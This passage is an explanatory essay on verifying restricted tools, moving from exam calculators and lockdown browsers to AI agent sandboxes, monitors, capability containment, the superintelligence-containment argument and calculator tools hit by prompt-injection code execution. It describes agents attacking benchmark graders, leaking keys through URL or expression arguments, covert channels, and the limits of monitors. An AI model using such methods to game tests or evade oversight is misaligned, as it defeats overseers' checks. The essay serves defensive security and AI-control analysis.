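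Texas students may use a calculator app on a device such as a tablet for STAAR, the state's school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR Calculator Policy* requires staff to disable all internet access and to lock the app down or put it in kiosk mode, which confines the device to one application. Staff must also clear the memory to factory settings before and after the test. The policy lists functions that staff must disable, including polynomial root finders and simultaneous equation solvers, and bans calculator apps on smartphones and smartwatches.

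These conditions resemble the rules for a handheld calculator, but meeting them depends on much more software. A NumWorks operating system fits into a 4-megabyte section of the calculator's storage, whereas a tablet's operating system takes up gigabytes. A tablet also normally has a radio, so someone has to set "no internet" correctly and the operating system has to enforce it. The Texas Education Agency refers schools to the manufacturer for help preparing a device, much as JCQ does for exam mode.

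The Dutch exams board, CvTE, does not approve software for computers as it does for calculators. For candidates who need a computer because of a disability or other support need, CvTE's *Digitale hulpmiddelen & applicaties* only sets conditions. The system must block open internet connections and Bluetooth, be able to run offline, and contain no AI components. The school's head must make the system suitably secure, and CvTE does not advise on which software to use. It warns that suppliers build for an international market, so a calculator built into exam software may have more or fewer functions than the Dutch exam allows.

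### Lockdown browsers

Many students take computer-based exams on their own laptops. A lockdown browser displays the exam and tries to block everything else, but products with this name differ in what they protect. Numbas' *Security* explains that its mathematics exams run entirely in the browser, so the student's own device must hold the information needed for marking. Numbas offers a lockdown app that hides this information but leaves the student's other programs and files accessible, including any stored notes. Safe Exam Browser, an open-source alternative, restricts the whole desktop to approved applications and websites.

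The most extensive audit is *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg et al., 2022), which surveyed 180 American law schools and the state bar associations, which license lawyers. Four exam suites accounted for 93% of the schools and all of the remote bar exams. The researchers reverse-engineered all four and considered how three kinds of people might bypass their security: an ordinary law student, a law student who could program, and an expert who might sell altered copies. They concluded that the anti-cheating measures in every suite were trivial to bypass, despite the vendors' promises of high security.

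The audit also shows that restrictions can intrude on the privacy of the people under them. Most of the suites installed a service with full access to the user's activities, and the software sent vendors system logs from before the exam began. A lockdown browser needs this access because it has to control a computer that somebody else owns. Each suite also had to detect whether it was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, because software running there cannot restrict the real computer. This detection can wrongly flag honest students. Safe Exam Browser 3.10.3 for Windows includes a fix for such false detections.

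In *Securing Electronic Exam Environments* (2023), Cronqvist and Kortesaari tried eight attacks on Safe Exam Browser as used at their own university, Chalmers in Sweden. Each attack worked on Windows, macOS or both. The browser failed six of their eight design principles. The other two concerned usability and use with large classes, which attacks cannot test. They concluded that the main design flaw was that students have to know the password protecting the exam's settings, so the exam server cannot verify that it is communicating with the real browser. Hiding the password is difficult on an ordinary laptop because the browser runs under the student's own account, which gives the student access to anything the browser can access.

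Cronqvist and Kortesaari proposed, but did not build, a redesign that would use a security chip in the laptop to hold secrets the student could not read. The chip would also send the exam server evidence that the laptop was running unaltered software, a technique called remote attestation. The server would then check the laptop roughly as an invigilator checks a NumWorks calculator by its light.

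Developers keep finding and fixing faults. Vulners' *Safe Exam Browser Security Vulnerability* (2024) records that versions before 3.6 leaked clipboard data from kiosk mode. Safe Exam Browser (2026) lists a Windows patch on 4 December 2025 and a macOS patch with a security improvement 12 days later. Götze's *This year’s most important security improvements* (2025) reports that the exam platform Exam.net improved its detection of modified copies of the browser in 2025. An authority that approved versions only once a year, as CvTE does for calculators, would either hold back security fixes or approve software that soon went out of date. The Chalmers exam platform had the first problem because it required a macOS version that was more than two years old.

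### Automatic graders

Programming teachers face a harder version of the problem. An automatic grader runs a student's program, compares the results with the expected answers and gives a mark. It has to run whatever code the student submits, so an allowlist of programs doesn't help. *DOMtutor* (2026) says the tight sandboxing this requires is full of subtle challenges, and recommends DOMjudge, a programming contest system that it says has solved them.

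The precautions are often quite simple. *An R Autograder for PrairieLearn* (2020) describes a grader for R, a statistical language that is hard to sandbox because R programs can manipulate R code. The grader runs inside a container, a sandbox that has its own files but shares the host computer's kernel. Only the administrator account can read the test files, and the student's code runs under another account with the lowest possible permissions. In *ICLF* (2026), the grader replaces the students' copies of the tests with the teacher's before running anything, in case students have altered them.

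Audits of graders have found serious weaknesses too. *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems* (Gast, Felix and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which each student's code runs in a separate container and the student gets a log of the failed tests. The researchers evaluated 11 systems and found that security problems can persist even with containers or virtual machines. Saligrama reports that graders on Gradescope, a widely used marking platform, have been vulnerable since 2016. The company has known since at least 2020 but has indicated that it cannot distribute a general fix.

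One advantage of the grader over a calculator or a lockdown browser is that it runs on the school's computer or its supplier's.

| System | Trusted part | Who has the machine | What staff can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments calculator without native programs | Bootloader, operating system and interpreters | Usually the candidate | The software version |
| NumWorks calculator, version 16 or later | Bootloader, kernel and official software | Usually the candidate | The light, after pressing reset |
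| Calculator app in kiosk mode | The device's whole operating system, the app and its settings | The school or the candidate | The settings |
| Lockdown browser | The laptop's whole operating system, the browser and the exam server | Usually the candidate | Signs of altered software |
| Automatic grader | The sandbox, the host's kernel and the marking program | The school or its supplier | The grader itself |

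Debroux considered graphing calculators insecure partly because their owners have unrestricted physical access to them. A candidate may have months before the exam to install an old version of the calculator's software or open its case. A program that a student submits to a grader can't do these things, and neither can an AI agent whose tools run on its developer's servers.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) applies the lessons of programming contests to AI agents that write code. Benchmarks for these agents have the same weakness as school graders, because the agent's code often runs where it can interfere with the marking. The paper's system, SplitBench, copies the agent's finished work into a fresh environment and runs it there on test inputs. The expected answers stay in a separate program outside that environment, which sends the inputs, receives the outputs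 and decides the result. Even if the agent's code took over the whole test environment, it would not find the answers there.

The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, and SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. The original graders passed 230 of 429 prepared attacks. SplitBench passed none, but the researchers accepted a converted task only if it rejected its attacks. In a harder test, agents could read all the grading code but not the answers, and SplitBench blocked three-quarters of the attacks they completed. Most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests that the tasks already had, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench.

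This result counts against the strong form of premise 6, that nobody can check a general-purpose system the way an exam board checks a calculator. The agent in SplitBench can run arbitrary code, but it cannot read the answers from the test environment because a separate program holds them, much as a calculator without a radio cannot transmit. The small interface between that program and the test environment is the one that matters.

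The reasoning still depends on isolation, which SplitBench provides with Docker containers. A fault in the host's kernel could break that isolation, and Houlamy and colleagues suggest lightweight virtual machines as a stronger replacement. The reasoning also applies only to the marking. None of the frameworks they compared, including their own, fully prevents an agent from misusing an online service that it has permission to reach.

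## What can be proved about a restricted interface

SplitBench keeps the expected answers away from an agent without anyone having to predict what the agent's code will do. How far that kind of reasoning extends matters for premise 4 (small interfaces) and premise 6 (general-purpose systems).

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A behavioural property of a program is a fact about what it does when it runs, such as whether it ever opens a network connection. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless every program has the property or none does. Computer scientists call such properties undecidable.

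The proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing had shown to be undecidable in the 1930s. Suppose a procedure halts(P, x) could always determine whether program P eventually stops on input x. A programmer could then write a program D that takes any program P, runs halts(P, P), and loops forever if the result is "stops" but stops if the result is "runs forever". Given itself as input, D would stop if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so halts cannot exist.

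No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever open a network connection. Suppose a procedure connects(Q) could do this for any program Q. To find out whether a program P stops on input x, a programmer could write a Q that simulates P on x without carrying out P's network calls, and then opens a connection. Q would open a connection if and only if P stops, so connects(Q) would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to deleting a file or sending an email.

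The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, a reader can see at once that a one-line program that prints the number 4 never opens a connection. A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by accepting only programs it can show to be harmless, as compilers for some typed languages do, even if this means rejecting some harmless programs.

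Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to real calculators, because it assumes unlimited memory. With finite memory, a program that never stops must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so an observer who waited long enough could tell that it would never stop. But the 24 kilobytes of main memory in a TI-83 Plus have 2^196,608 possible states, a number with about 59,000 digits, so waiting for a repeat is not a practical test.

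Rice's theorem makes an exception for questions whose answer is the same for every program, and this exception is what matters for restricted tools. If a calculator has no radio, no program it runs can transmit by radio. Withholding a capability therefore replaces an undecidable question about programs with a question about the machine they run on.

### Small interfaces with many cases

A calculator that can only add, subtract, multiply and divide pairs of eight-digit numbers has 4 × 10^8 × 10^8 = 4 × 10^16 possible inputs, because there are four operations and each number has 10^8 possible values. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 4 × 10^7 seconds, or about 463 days. An engineer can check that the same calculator has no radio without running any tests, by opening it and looking inside.

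Premise 4 is therefore ambiguous. This calculator's interface is about as small as an interface can be, yet testing every case would take over a year. The radio check is easy because the calculator has few capabilities, however many inputs are possible.

A proof can also cover the arithmetic if someone can see how the calculator works inside. Suppose it adds one digit at a time and carries to the next. Each step has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, because it adds two digits with or without a carry. An engineer who has checked those 200 cases and that the steps connect properly has covered every possible sum. An invigilator can't use this shortcut because they can't see the calculator's internal structure.

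### When permissions can spread

A calculator's capabilities should stay fixed during an exam, but programs on an ordinary computer can pass permissions to one another. A list of their initial permissions therefore doesn't show which permissions they could have later. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone could work that out in advance.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command changes the table by entering or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects, but only if certain rights are already present. For instance, a command can check that Sam has the "own" right over a file and then enter "read" in Joe's cell for that file.

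A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not hold it before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every such system and every starting table, whether a given right can leak.

The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject "owns" the one that represents the next square. The rights a subject holds over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is at that square, the machine's state. Commands update these rights to match each step of the machine, and create a new subject whenever it needs more tape. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly if the machine reaches that state, so deciding whether it leaks is the halting problem again. One fixed set of commands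 is enough, as long as it simulates a machine that can run any program.

Later researchers looked for restrictions that make the question decidable.

| Restriction on the system | Can a procedure decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Nobody can delete or destroy anything | No |
| The same, and each command tests only one condition | Yes |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes, but no known method is fast for all such systems |
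| Nobody can create subjects or objects | Yes, but no known method is fast for all such systems |
| The Graham-Denning rules for file owners | Yes, in time proportional to the cube of the input size |
| The take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

The restriction to single operations comes from the 1976 paper, which describes it as too severe for realistic systems. Even creating a file on Unix takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the paper's proof of how hard the single-operation case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The results for systems without deletion come from Harrison and Ruzzo's later work, as Bishop recounts in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

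These results count against a simple reading of premise 4. A system can have few rules and still be undecidable, because decidability depends on how the rules combine. The results also count against premise 6, because the general result doesn't carry over to every system people use. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that the question is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own files. Their fast method for the Graham-Denning rules is a counterexample. Harrison and colleagues had themselves cautioned that their theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems. It only meant that those people had to work on restricted or individual cases.

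### A take-grant example

The take-grant model represents a system as a diagram in which arrows between subjects and objects carry rights. It has four rules:

- **Take:** a subject with the take right over something can acquire any right that thing holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
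- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

Suppose a backup program may read a file of passwords and an agent may not. The backup program also has the take right over the agent, so that it can reach whatever the agent can read. The agent has no right over the backup program. Permissions appear to flow only from the agent to the backup program, but if the two cooperate, the agent can get the passwords in four steps:

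1. The agent creates a folder, over which it holds the take and grant rights.
2. The backup program takes the agent's grant right over the folder.
3. The backup program grants the folder the right to read the passwords. (In this model, passive objects can hold rights too.)
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

If the designer deletes the backup program's take right over the agent, and no other chain of take or grant arrows links the two, the agent can never acquire the right to read the passwords. Two things are connected if a chain of take or grant arrows links them, regardless of which way the arrows point. Taking and granting move rights only between things that are already connected. Creating something connects it only to its creator, and removing a right connects nothing. So no sequence of steps can join two separate groups of connected things, however long it is and however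 many folders either program creates, and the right to read the passwords stays in the backup program's group.

*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a procedure whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. The full test only requires following arrows in the starting diagram, but it is more complicated than checking for a connection, because the arrows have to point in suitable directions where passive objects lie along the chain.

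The four-step leak needs the backup program's help. Bishop sets out a separate test for theft, in which nobody who holds the right gives it away. To steal the right to read the passwords, the agent would need the take right over the backup program, and nobody holds that right, so nobody can pass it on. Whether the original design is acceptable therefore depends on how far the designer trusts the backup program. If that program were a language model that read untrusted text, prompt injection might make it carry out its part of the leak.

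Information can also move without any transfer of rights. Suppose the designer deletes the take right but lets the backup program write to a log that the agent reads. The backup program can copy the passwords into the log. The agent never acquires the right to read the password file, so a test that tracks only rights misses the leak. Bishop handles such cases with additional rules for drawing a dashed arrow wherever one party could learn what another knows.

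### Confinement and covert channels

A customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data faces a similar risk. The program needs the data to do its job, but it might also pass the data to the program's owner. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) called preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that leaking data, unlike giving wrong answers, usually leaves no evidence.

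Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file the owner can open later. Others use channels the program legitimately needs. If the owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, for example, the program can encode data in the amount. Covert channels use something that nobody meant to carry information. A program can alternate between heavy computing and disk access while another program on the same machine measures how the system slows down and speeds up. This channel may be slow and noisy, but with suitable coding it can carry data reliably.

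A program that is only allowed to read files can sometimes still send information. Some systems stop anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. On such a system, a confined program can open a file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and its partner can tell which by trying to write to the file. If they use two more files to coordinate their timing, the two programs can exchange any message one bit at a time.

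Total isolation would prevent all of this, but a program that can't call any other program, including the operating system, is rarely useful. Lampson instead proposed letting the customer decide what goes into each remaining channel. The customer could work out the bill in advance from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses to hide its real activity. Where that takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit how many bits get through.

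All these measures require someone to identify the channels first. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and the six examples he gave were all the kinds he could think of. A proof of confinement therefore covers only the channels someone has listed. Covert channels arise where programs share resources, which supports premise 4. An agent's sandbox on a cloud server may share a processor, disk and network with strangers' programs, while exam calculators share none of these with each other.

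### What a monitor can enforce

Developers often put a monitor between an agent and its tools to inspect each call and stop the agent before a forbidden one. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which policies such a monitor could enforce. The monitor's decisions can depend only on the steps so far in the current run, not on future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances. So it can enforce a policy only if every violation shows up after finitely many steps of a single run and nothing later can undo it. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties.

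A monitor can enforce rules about access because breaking one means taking a specific forbidden step. One of Schneider's example rules bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every attempt to send in the second state.

Watching a single run cannot establish whether an agent has followed a rule about what information reaches whom. Suppose an agent reads a medical record and then books a meeting for three o'clock. Whether the time reveals anything about the record depends on what the agent would have booked if the record had been different, which the run does not show. Similarly, an invigilator cannot tell from a correct answer alone whether the candidate worked it out or copied it.

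A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary. If the calendar agent had been barred from sending email after reading the calendar, it could not have revealed the medical appointment, but it also could not have done its job of telling colleagues that the meeting had moved.

A monitor also can't guarantee that something good will eventually happen, such as a customer receiving a service after paying for it, because it can only stop a program. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, later corrected parts of this theory and extended it to systems that rewrite a program before running it.

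Even for a suitable policy, the monitor has to observe every relevant step, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. Schneider warned that a system may contain many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that the policy's definition of sending has to include them all. A developer can list these ways in an afternoon if the AI has three narrow tools, but if it has a command shell, the list includes every program on the machine that can use the network.

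### Capability containment

The property that restricted tools can most plausibly guarantee is capability containment, which means that every possible run uses only capabilities from a declared set. In symbols, C(run) ⊆ D for every possible run, where C(run) is the set of capabilities the run uses and D is the declared set. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, defines a version for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load.

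A gate that receives every tool call and refuses those outside D is enough to enforce containment on the calls themselves. Because the gate checks each call separately, no sequence of calls it allows can include a forbidden one, whatever the model's skill or intentions. Metere's definition is stricter because it also counts refused calls. A gate cannot prevent a model from attempting a forbidden call, so it can guarantee containment only for the calls it allows.

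A permitted call may start a script that does more than the call declared. Metere therefore analyses each script before it runs. Rice's theorem rules out a method that finds the exact effects of every script, so the analysis is designed to overestimate them. If a script builds new code while running, the analysis treats it as capable of any effect. The released software searches scripts for known patterns, so in practice its reliability is limited by its list of patterns.

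Metere also searches possible sequences of calls for actions missing from the audit log, though containment at the gate doesn't require this search. With ten declared capabilities and one extra symbol for anything else, there are 11^8, or about 214 million, sequences of eight calls, which a computer can check quickly. For 100 calls, which Metere gives as a typical limit, there are more than 10^104 sequences, far too many to check one by one.

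A proof of containment shows only that an agent stays within the declared set D, whatever that set allows. The calendar agent used only its three declared tools, so it satisfied containment even as it revealed the appointment. A general-purpose agent can satisfy it too, if D includes a command shell with full access to the machine and the network. The proof would be valid but would rule out almost nothing. This suggests revising premise 6 to say that people can verify containment for a general-purpose system, but they learn little from the result unless something else limits what the general-purpose tool can reach.

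The arguments of a permitted call can also carry data out. Suppose an agent may fetch web pages, and each address can contain 100 characters drawn from 64 symbols (52 upper- and lower-case letters, ten digits and two punctuation marks). Each character carries 6 bits, so the address can carry 600 bits, and a 256-bit encryption key fits in 43 characters. An agent with access to such a key can leak it in a single permitted call by requesting a page from an attacker's website with the key in the address.

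Metere calculates a much lower limit on such leaks, log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call, where |D| is the number of declared capabilities. With ten capabilities, this is about 3.5 bits. But the formula counts only which capability the agent chose, as if calls had no arguments. To get close to this limit, a developer would also have to restrict the arguments. If the agent could choose only from 16 fixed addresses, each choice would carry 4 bits, and leaking the key that way would take 64 calls. The order and number of calls would then be easier to monitor, though their timing could still carry information. Metere's guarantee also does not cover the agent's ordinary messages to the user, which use no declared capability but can contain anything the agent has read.

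### The argument that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to argue for something much stronger than premise 6. Their subject is superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always decide whether running program R on input D would harm people.
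2. For any program T and input I, someone could write a program that first runs T on I in isolation, and then performs an operation that harms people.
3. That program harms people exactly if T stops on I. So Harm would solve the halting problem, and no such procedure can exist.
4. A superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Deciding whether it will do harm is therefore as hard as deciding this for programs in general.

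Steps 1 to 3 have the same structure as the proof of Rice's theorem and are sound. The dispute is about step 4. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, objects that engineers don't have to handle arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but there is still a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and write its code to be easier to verify.

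Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a system meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be so restricted. CSER answers that those problems are not arbitrary either, and that a system could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs. It accepts that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice and considers this a serious source of risk.

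Even if the system can run any program, a designer can use a boundary that blocks too much, such as one that withholds the network from harmless and harmful programs alike. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. The theorem rules out only strategies that always do both, so a boundary that also blocks harmless actions remains possible. It can be decidable whether such a boundary is in place even when the behaviour of the program inside is undecidable. The proof itself depends on a boundary of this kind, because step 2 assumes that T can't harm anyone while it runs in isolation.

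The drawback is that the designer can no longer promise that the system will do no harm, only that it lacks certain capabilities, because harm is not a single operation that can be left out of an interface. A system that can only answer questions could still persuade someone to act for it, a risk that Alfonseca and colleagues discuss. They mention a proposal to restrict such a system to yes-or-no answers, which would limit each answer to one bit. Like the ban on email after reading the calendar, this strengthens the guarantee but makes the system less useful.

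So the theorem gives premise 6 little support. It shows that a perfect detector of harmful programs is impossible, but the invigilator who checks for a cable doesn't have one for dishonest candidates either.

### What the seL4 proof covers

A decidable boundary still has to work as designed. Bishop calls a model of access rights "safe" if its rules can't lead to a leak, and a real system "secure" only if it correctly implements a safe model. People prove safety far more often than security because correct implementation is much harder to show.

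seL4 is a well-known case in which engineers did the harder part. It is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that manages memory, schedules programs and passes messages between them, while ordinary programs handle files and most devices. A program on seL4 can affect anything outside itself only through capabilities that it holds, and the designers based their model of how capabilities spread on take-grant. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code always behave as its formal specification describes. The work took about 20 person-years, a cost that AI is now reducing.

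The proof covers every input and every sequence of calls to the kernel, so it rules out whole classes of faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that, in a suitably configured system, programs can't change data without the right capability or read data they aren't supposed to see.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that several hundred lines of hand-written assembly were correct, that the kernel started up properly and that the processor worked as its manual described. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the machine code. Users still have to trust the hardware. The proofs about reading data also leave out timing, so they do not rule out Lampson's example of a program that signals by changing the load on the machine.

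Most of the software on a computer that runs seL4 is outside the proof. Even if an agent and its tools have many faults, the kernel will still confine each program to the capabilities it holds. But somebody has to choose those capabilities, and if a developer gives the agent's program access to the network driver, a fully verified kernel will let the agent use it.

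## Building a calculator tool for a language model

A tool that only does arithmetic should be much easier to verify than an operating-system kernel, so it is a fair first test of premise 5, that developers can restrict AI tools the way exam calculators are restricted. Developers have been giving language models calculator tools for years, but several of those tools would run almost any program.

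### The LangChain calculators

LangChain, an open-source library for building applications around language models, included a component called LLMMathChain for answering arithmetic questions. The model translated a question into code, LangChain ran the code, and the application returned the result. Early versions ran the code with exec, a Python function that executes any Python program. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, prompt injection could therefore make LLMMathChain execute arbitrary code. That code could do anything the application could, which might include reading customer files or using the network.

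LangChain's developers replaced exec with numexpr, a library for fast numerical calculation whose evaluate function takes a mathematical expression and returns its value. However, as Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains, evaluate used eval, a Python function that computes the value of any Python expression, and did not properly check the text first. A Python expression can call functions, including ones that open files or start other programs. Researchers found the flaw in July 2023, three months after MITRE published the first one. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), LangChain released a patch in version 0.0.308, and numexpr is now an optional part of the library. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-39631 numexpr* (2023) lists every numexpr version before 2.8.5 as vulnerable.

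On 5 October 2023, about five weeks after GitLab published its advisory, LangChain's developers introduced LLMSymbolicMathChain, a tool for algebra. It used sympify, a SymPy function that turns text into a symbolic formula. Sympify also relies on eval, so this tool could run arbitrary code too. OSV's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

Whether a tool is general-purpose depends on the full range of inputs it accepts, and all of these tools accepted Python. They looked like calculators to an application developer because they had mathematical names, took a question and returned an answer. Testing them with sums would not have revealed the problem, because exec and eval do sums correctly. The developers who chose numexpr and sympify could easily miss it, because the call to eval was inside someone else's library.

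### Calculators with the same fault in 2025 and 2026

Developers have continued to make this mistake. MCP Calculate Server offers mathematical functions to agents through the common protocol for tool servers. Before version 0.1.1, it passed expressions to eval without proper checks, according to MITRE's *MCP Calculate Server* (2026), which rates the severity at 9.8. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55546* describes another 2026 case, in which qwed-mcp's function for verifying mathematical claims passed both the expression and the claimed result to a SymPy parser that calls eval. The function could therefore run any code the model sent.

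The JavaScript library expr-eval has its own parser, the part of a program that works out the structure of a text, which its developers wrote as a safer alternative to JavaScript's eval. Over 250 other packages depended on the library. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025), an attacker could still run commands on the host computer by adding functions to the list of names that an expression could use. The patch added an allowlist of safe functions and required developers to register any others.

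A tool that avoids eval can still be general-purpose if its expressions can name arbitrary functions. The simplest fix is to leave names out of the calculator's language.

### A calculator with a written grammar

A grammar is a set of rules that defines exactly which texts belong to a language. The following grammar covers numbers, four operations and brackets:

```
expression = term { ("+" | "-") term }
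term       = factor { ("*" | "/") factor }
factor     = number | "(" expression ")"
number     = digit { digit } [ "." digit { digit } ]
digit      = "0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | "6" | "7" | "8" | "9"
```

A vertical bar means "or", braces mean "repeated zero or more times", and square brackets mean "optional". Because terms are parts of expressions, 2+3\*4 means 2+(3\*4). The grammar has no letters or spaces. It also doesn't allow a number to start with a minus sign, so the model has to write minus five as 0-5.

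The tool refuses any text longer than 200 characters. It then parses the text according to the grammar and refuses it if any character doesn't fit. Otherwise, it calculates the answer itself, using exact fractions, and never passes the text to eval. As an extra precaution, the developer runs the tool as a separate process that has no access to files or the network, and stops it after a tenth of a second.

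Suppose the model sends `(12.5+7.5)*3`:

1. The text has 12 characters, so it passes the length check.
2. The first character is an opening bracket, so the parser expects an expression and then a closing bracket. It finds 12.5, a plus sign, 7.5 and the bracket.
3. The next character is an asterisk, so the parser expects another factor. It finds 3, and the text ends there, so the parser accepts it.
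4. The tool adds 25/2 and 15/2 to get 20, multiplies by 3 and returns 60.

Suppose the model sends `sqrt(16)`. An expression has to start with a digit or an opening bracket, so the parser rejects the text at the letter "s", regardless of what "sqrt" means or whether square roots are harmless. It would reject a request to open a file at the first letter for the same reason. The parser also rejects `2**3`, Python's notation for 2³, at the second asterisk, because a number or an opening bracket has to follow the first.

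The grammar leaves out powers because they would make it hard to limit the size of numbers. The expression 9^(9^9) contains only three digits, but its value has about 370 million. With only four operations, the 200-character limit on expressions also limits the size of every result. The size of a fraction here means the larger of its numerator and denominator, ignoring any minus sign. A number written with n digits has a size below 10^n. Multiplying or dividing two fractions gives a result whose size is at most the product of their sizes, and adding or subtracting them gives at most twice that product. An expression with N digits and k operators therefore has a size below 10^N × 2^k. Each digit and operator takes up one character, so N + k is at most 200 and every result has a size below 10^200.

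A text of 200 characters can also hold at most 99 operations, because each one needs an operator and another number. A computer can do 99 operations on 200-digit numbers well within the time limit, so the tool should reach that limit only if something has gone wrong.

The Python library python-statemachine already uses this approach. Its documentation describes an evaluator that allows only listed kinds of expression, such as comparisons and arithmetic. The library uses this evaluator by default because the files it loads may come from untrusted sources.

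### What the proof covers

The proof should show that, for every possible text, the tool returns the exact value, a division-by-zero error or a refusal within a fixed number of steps, and has no other effect. Testing every case is impossible because the grammar uses 17 different characters, and those alone can form 17^200 texts of 200 characters, a number with 247 digits.

A proof can follow the grammar instead. The part of the tool that calculates needs only five cases, one for a plain number and one for each operation. An engineer can read the code for each case and check that it does the right arithmetic and nothing else. Every accepted expression combines these cases, so the same is true of every expression, however deeply its brackets are nested. The engineer also has to show that the parser always stops and accepts only what the grammar allows. The whole program might be about a hundred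 lines long, so this is manageable.

Premise 5 holds for this tool, and the evidence for it is better than most exam authorities have for exam mode. A third party can read the tool's code and check that the developer is running that version, whereas schools usually have to rely on a manufacturer's statement.

The trusted part is larger than those hundred lines. It also includes the programming language's interpreter or compiler, its arithmetic library, the operating system, the processor, and the software that receives the model's tool call and passes its text to the parser. The separate process helps because an attacker who found a fault in the parser would still have to get past the operating system's restrictions to reach a file.

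The proof does not show that the model sent the right calculation. Suppose a shop takes 20% off an £80 jacket and a customer asks for the new price. The model should send 80\*0.8, which gives 64. If it sends 80\*0.2, the tool correctly returns 16, but the customer gets the wrong price. The model could also misreport the result or not use the tool at all. Exam boards deliberately leave candidates to decide when to use the calculator, what to enter and how to report the result.

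It also matters who operates the tool. An expression, like a web address, has room for a 256-bit encryption key, which takes at most 78 digits. If the model sends an expression containing a key to a calculator on a stranger's tool server, the stranger receives the key, even though the calculator does only arithmetic. The developer can avoid this by running the calculator on their own computer and keeping no record. Exams don't have this problem, because the calculator stays on the candidate's desk and has no connection to its manufacturer.

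### Monty

The grammar-based calculator can't work out a standard deviation from a list or look up a price. A developer could add these functions one by one, but models already write Python well, and a short program can do many steps at once. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* reports 5,276 test runs with eight models. The models had the same tools but called them either one at a time or from programs they wrote. On long tasks, calling tools from programs raised the success rate of seven models, in one case from 64% to 94%, while the eighth succeeded every time either way.

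Pydantic, a company that makes software for Python developers, had already struggled to run such programs safely. Its earlier tool, mcp-run-python, ran Python inside a JavaScript environment but didn't isolate the two. Any Python program could access the JavaScript environment and take over the server, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026).

Talk Python's *Monty* (2026), an interview with Pydantic's creator, Samuel Colvin, describes Monty as a Python interpreter that Pydantic wrote from scratch to run code from language models. It supports only part of Python. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that the interpreter has no operation for reading a file, opening a connection or starting another program, which makes it more like a calculator with no radio than one with its radio switched off. By default, programs in Monty can still read the clock and get random numbers. Pydantic calls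 the clock a weak capability because a program can use it to measure elapsed time, which some covert channels require, but developers can freeze the clock.

The developer has to supply anything else the program needs. In an example from Pydantic's *Monty*, a model works out how long the energy in a chocolate bar could power a 10-watt bulb. The developer supplies one function, which returns the number of calories in a food. When the model's program calls this function, Monty pauses the program and the developer's software looks up the answer, 230, without giving the program access to the food database. Monty then resumes the program, which calculates 26.7 hours.

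### How Monty has held up

Pydantic has tested Monty mainly by paying people to attack it. In the first round, in April 2026, it offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from outside the sandbox. Participants sent almost 1.5 million requests, and Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs found the secret in less than 48 hours.

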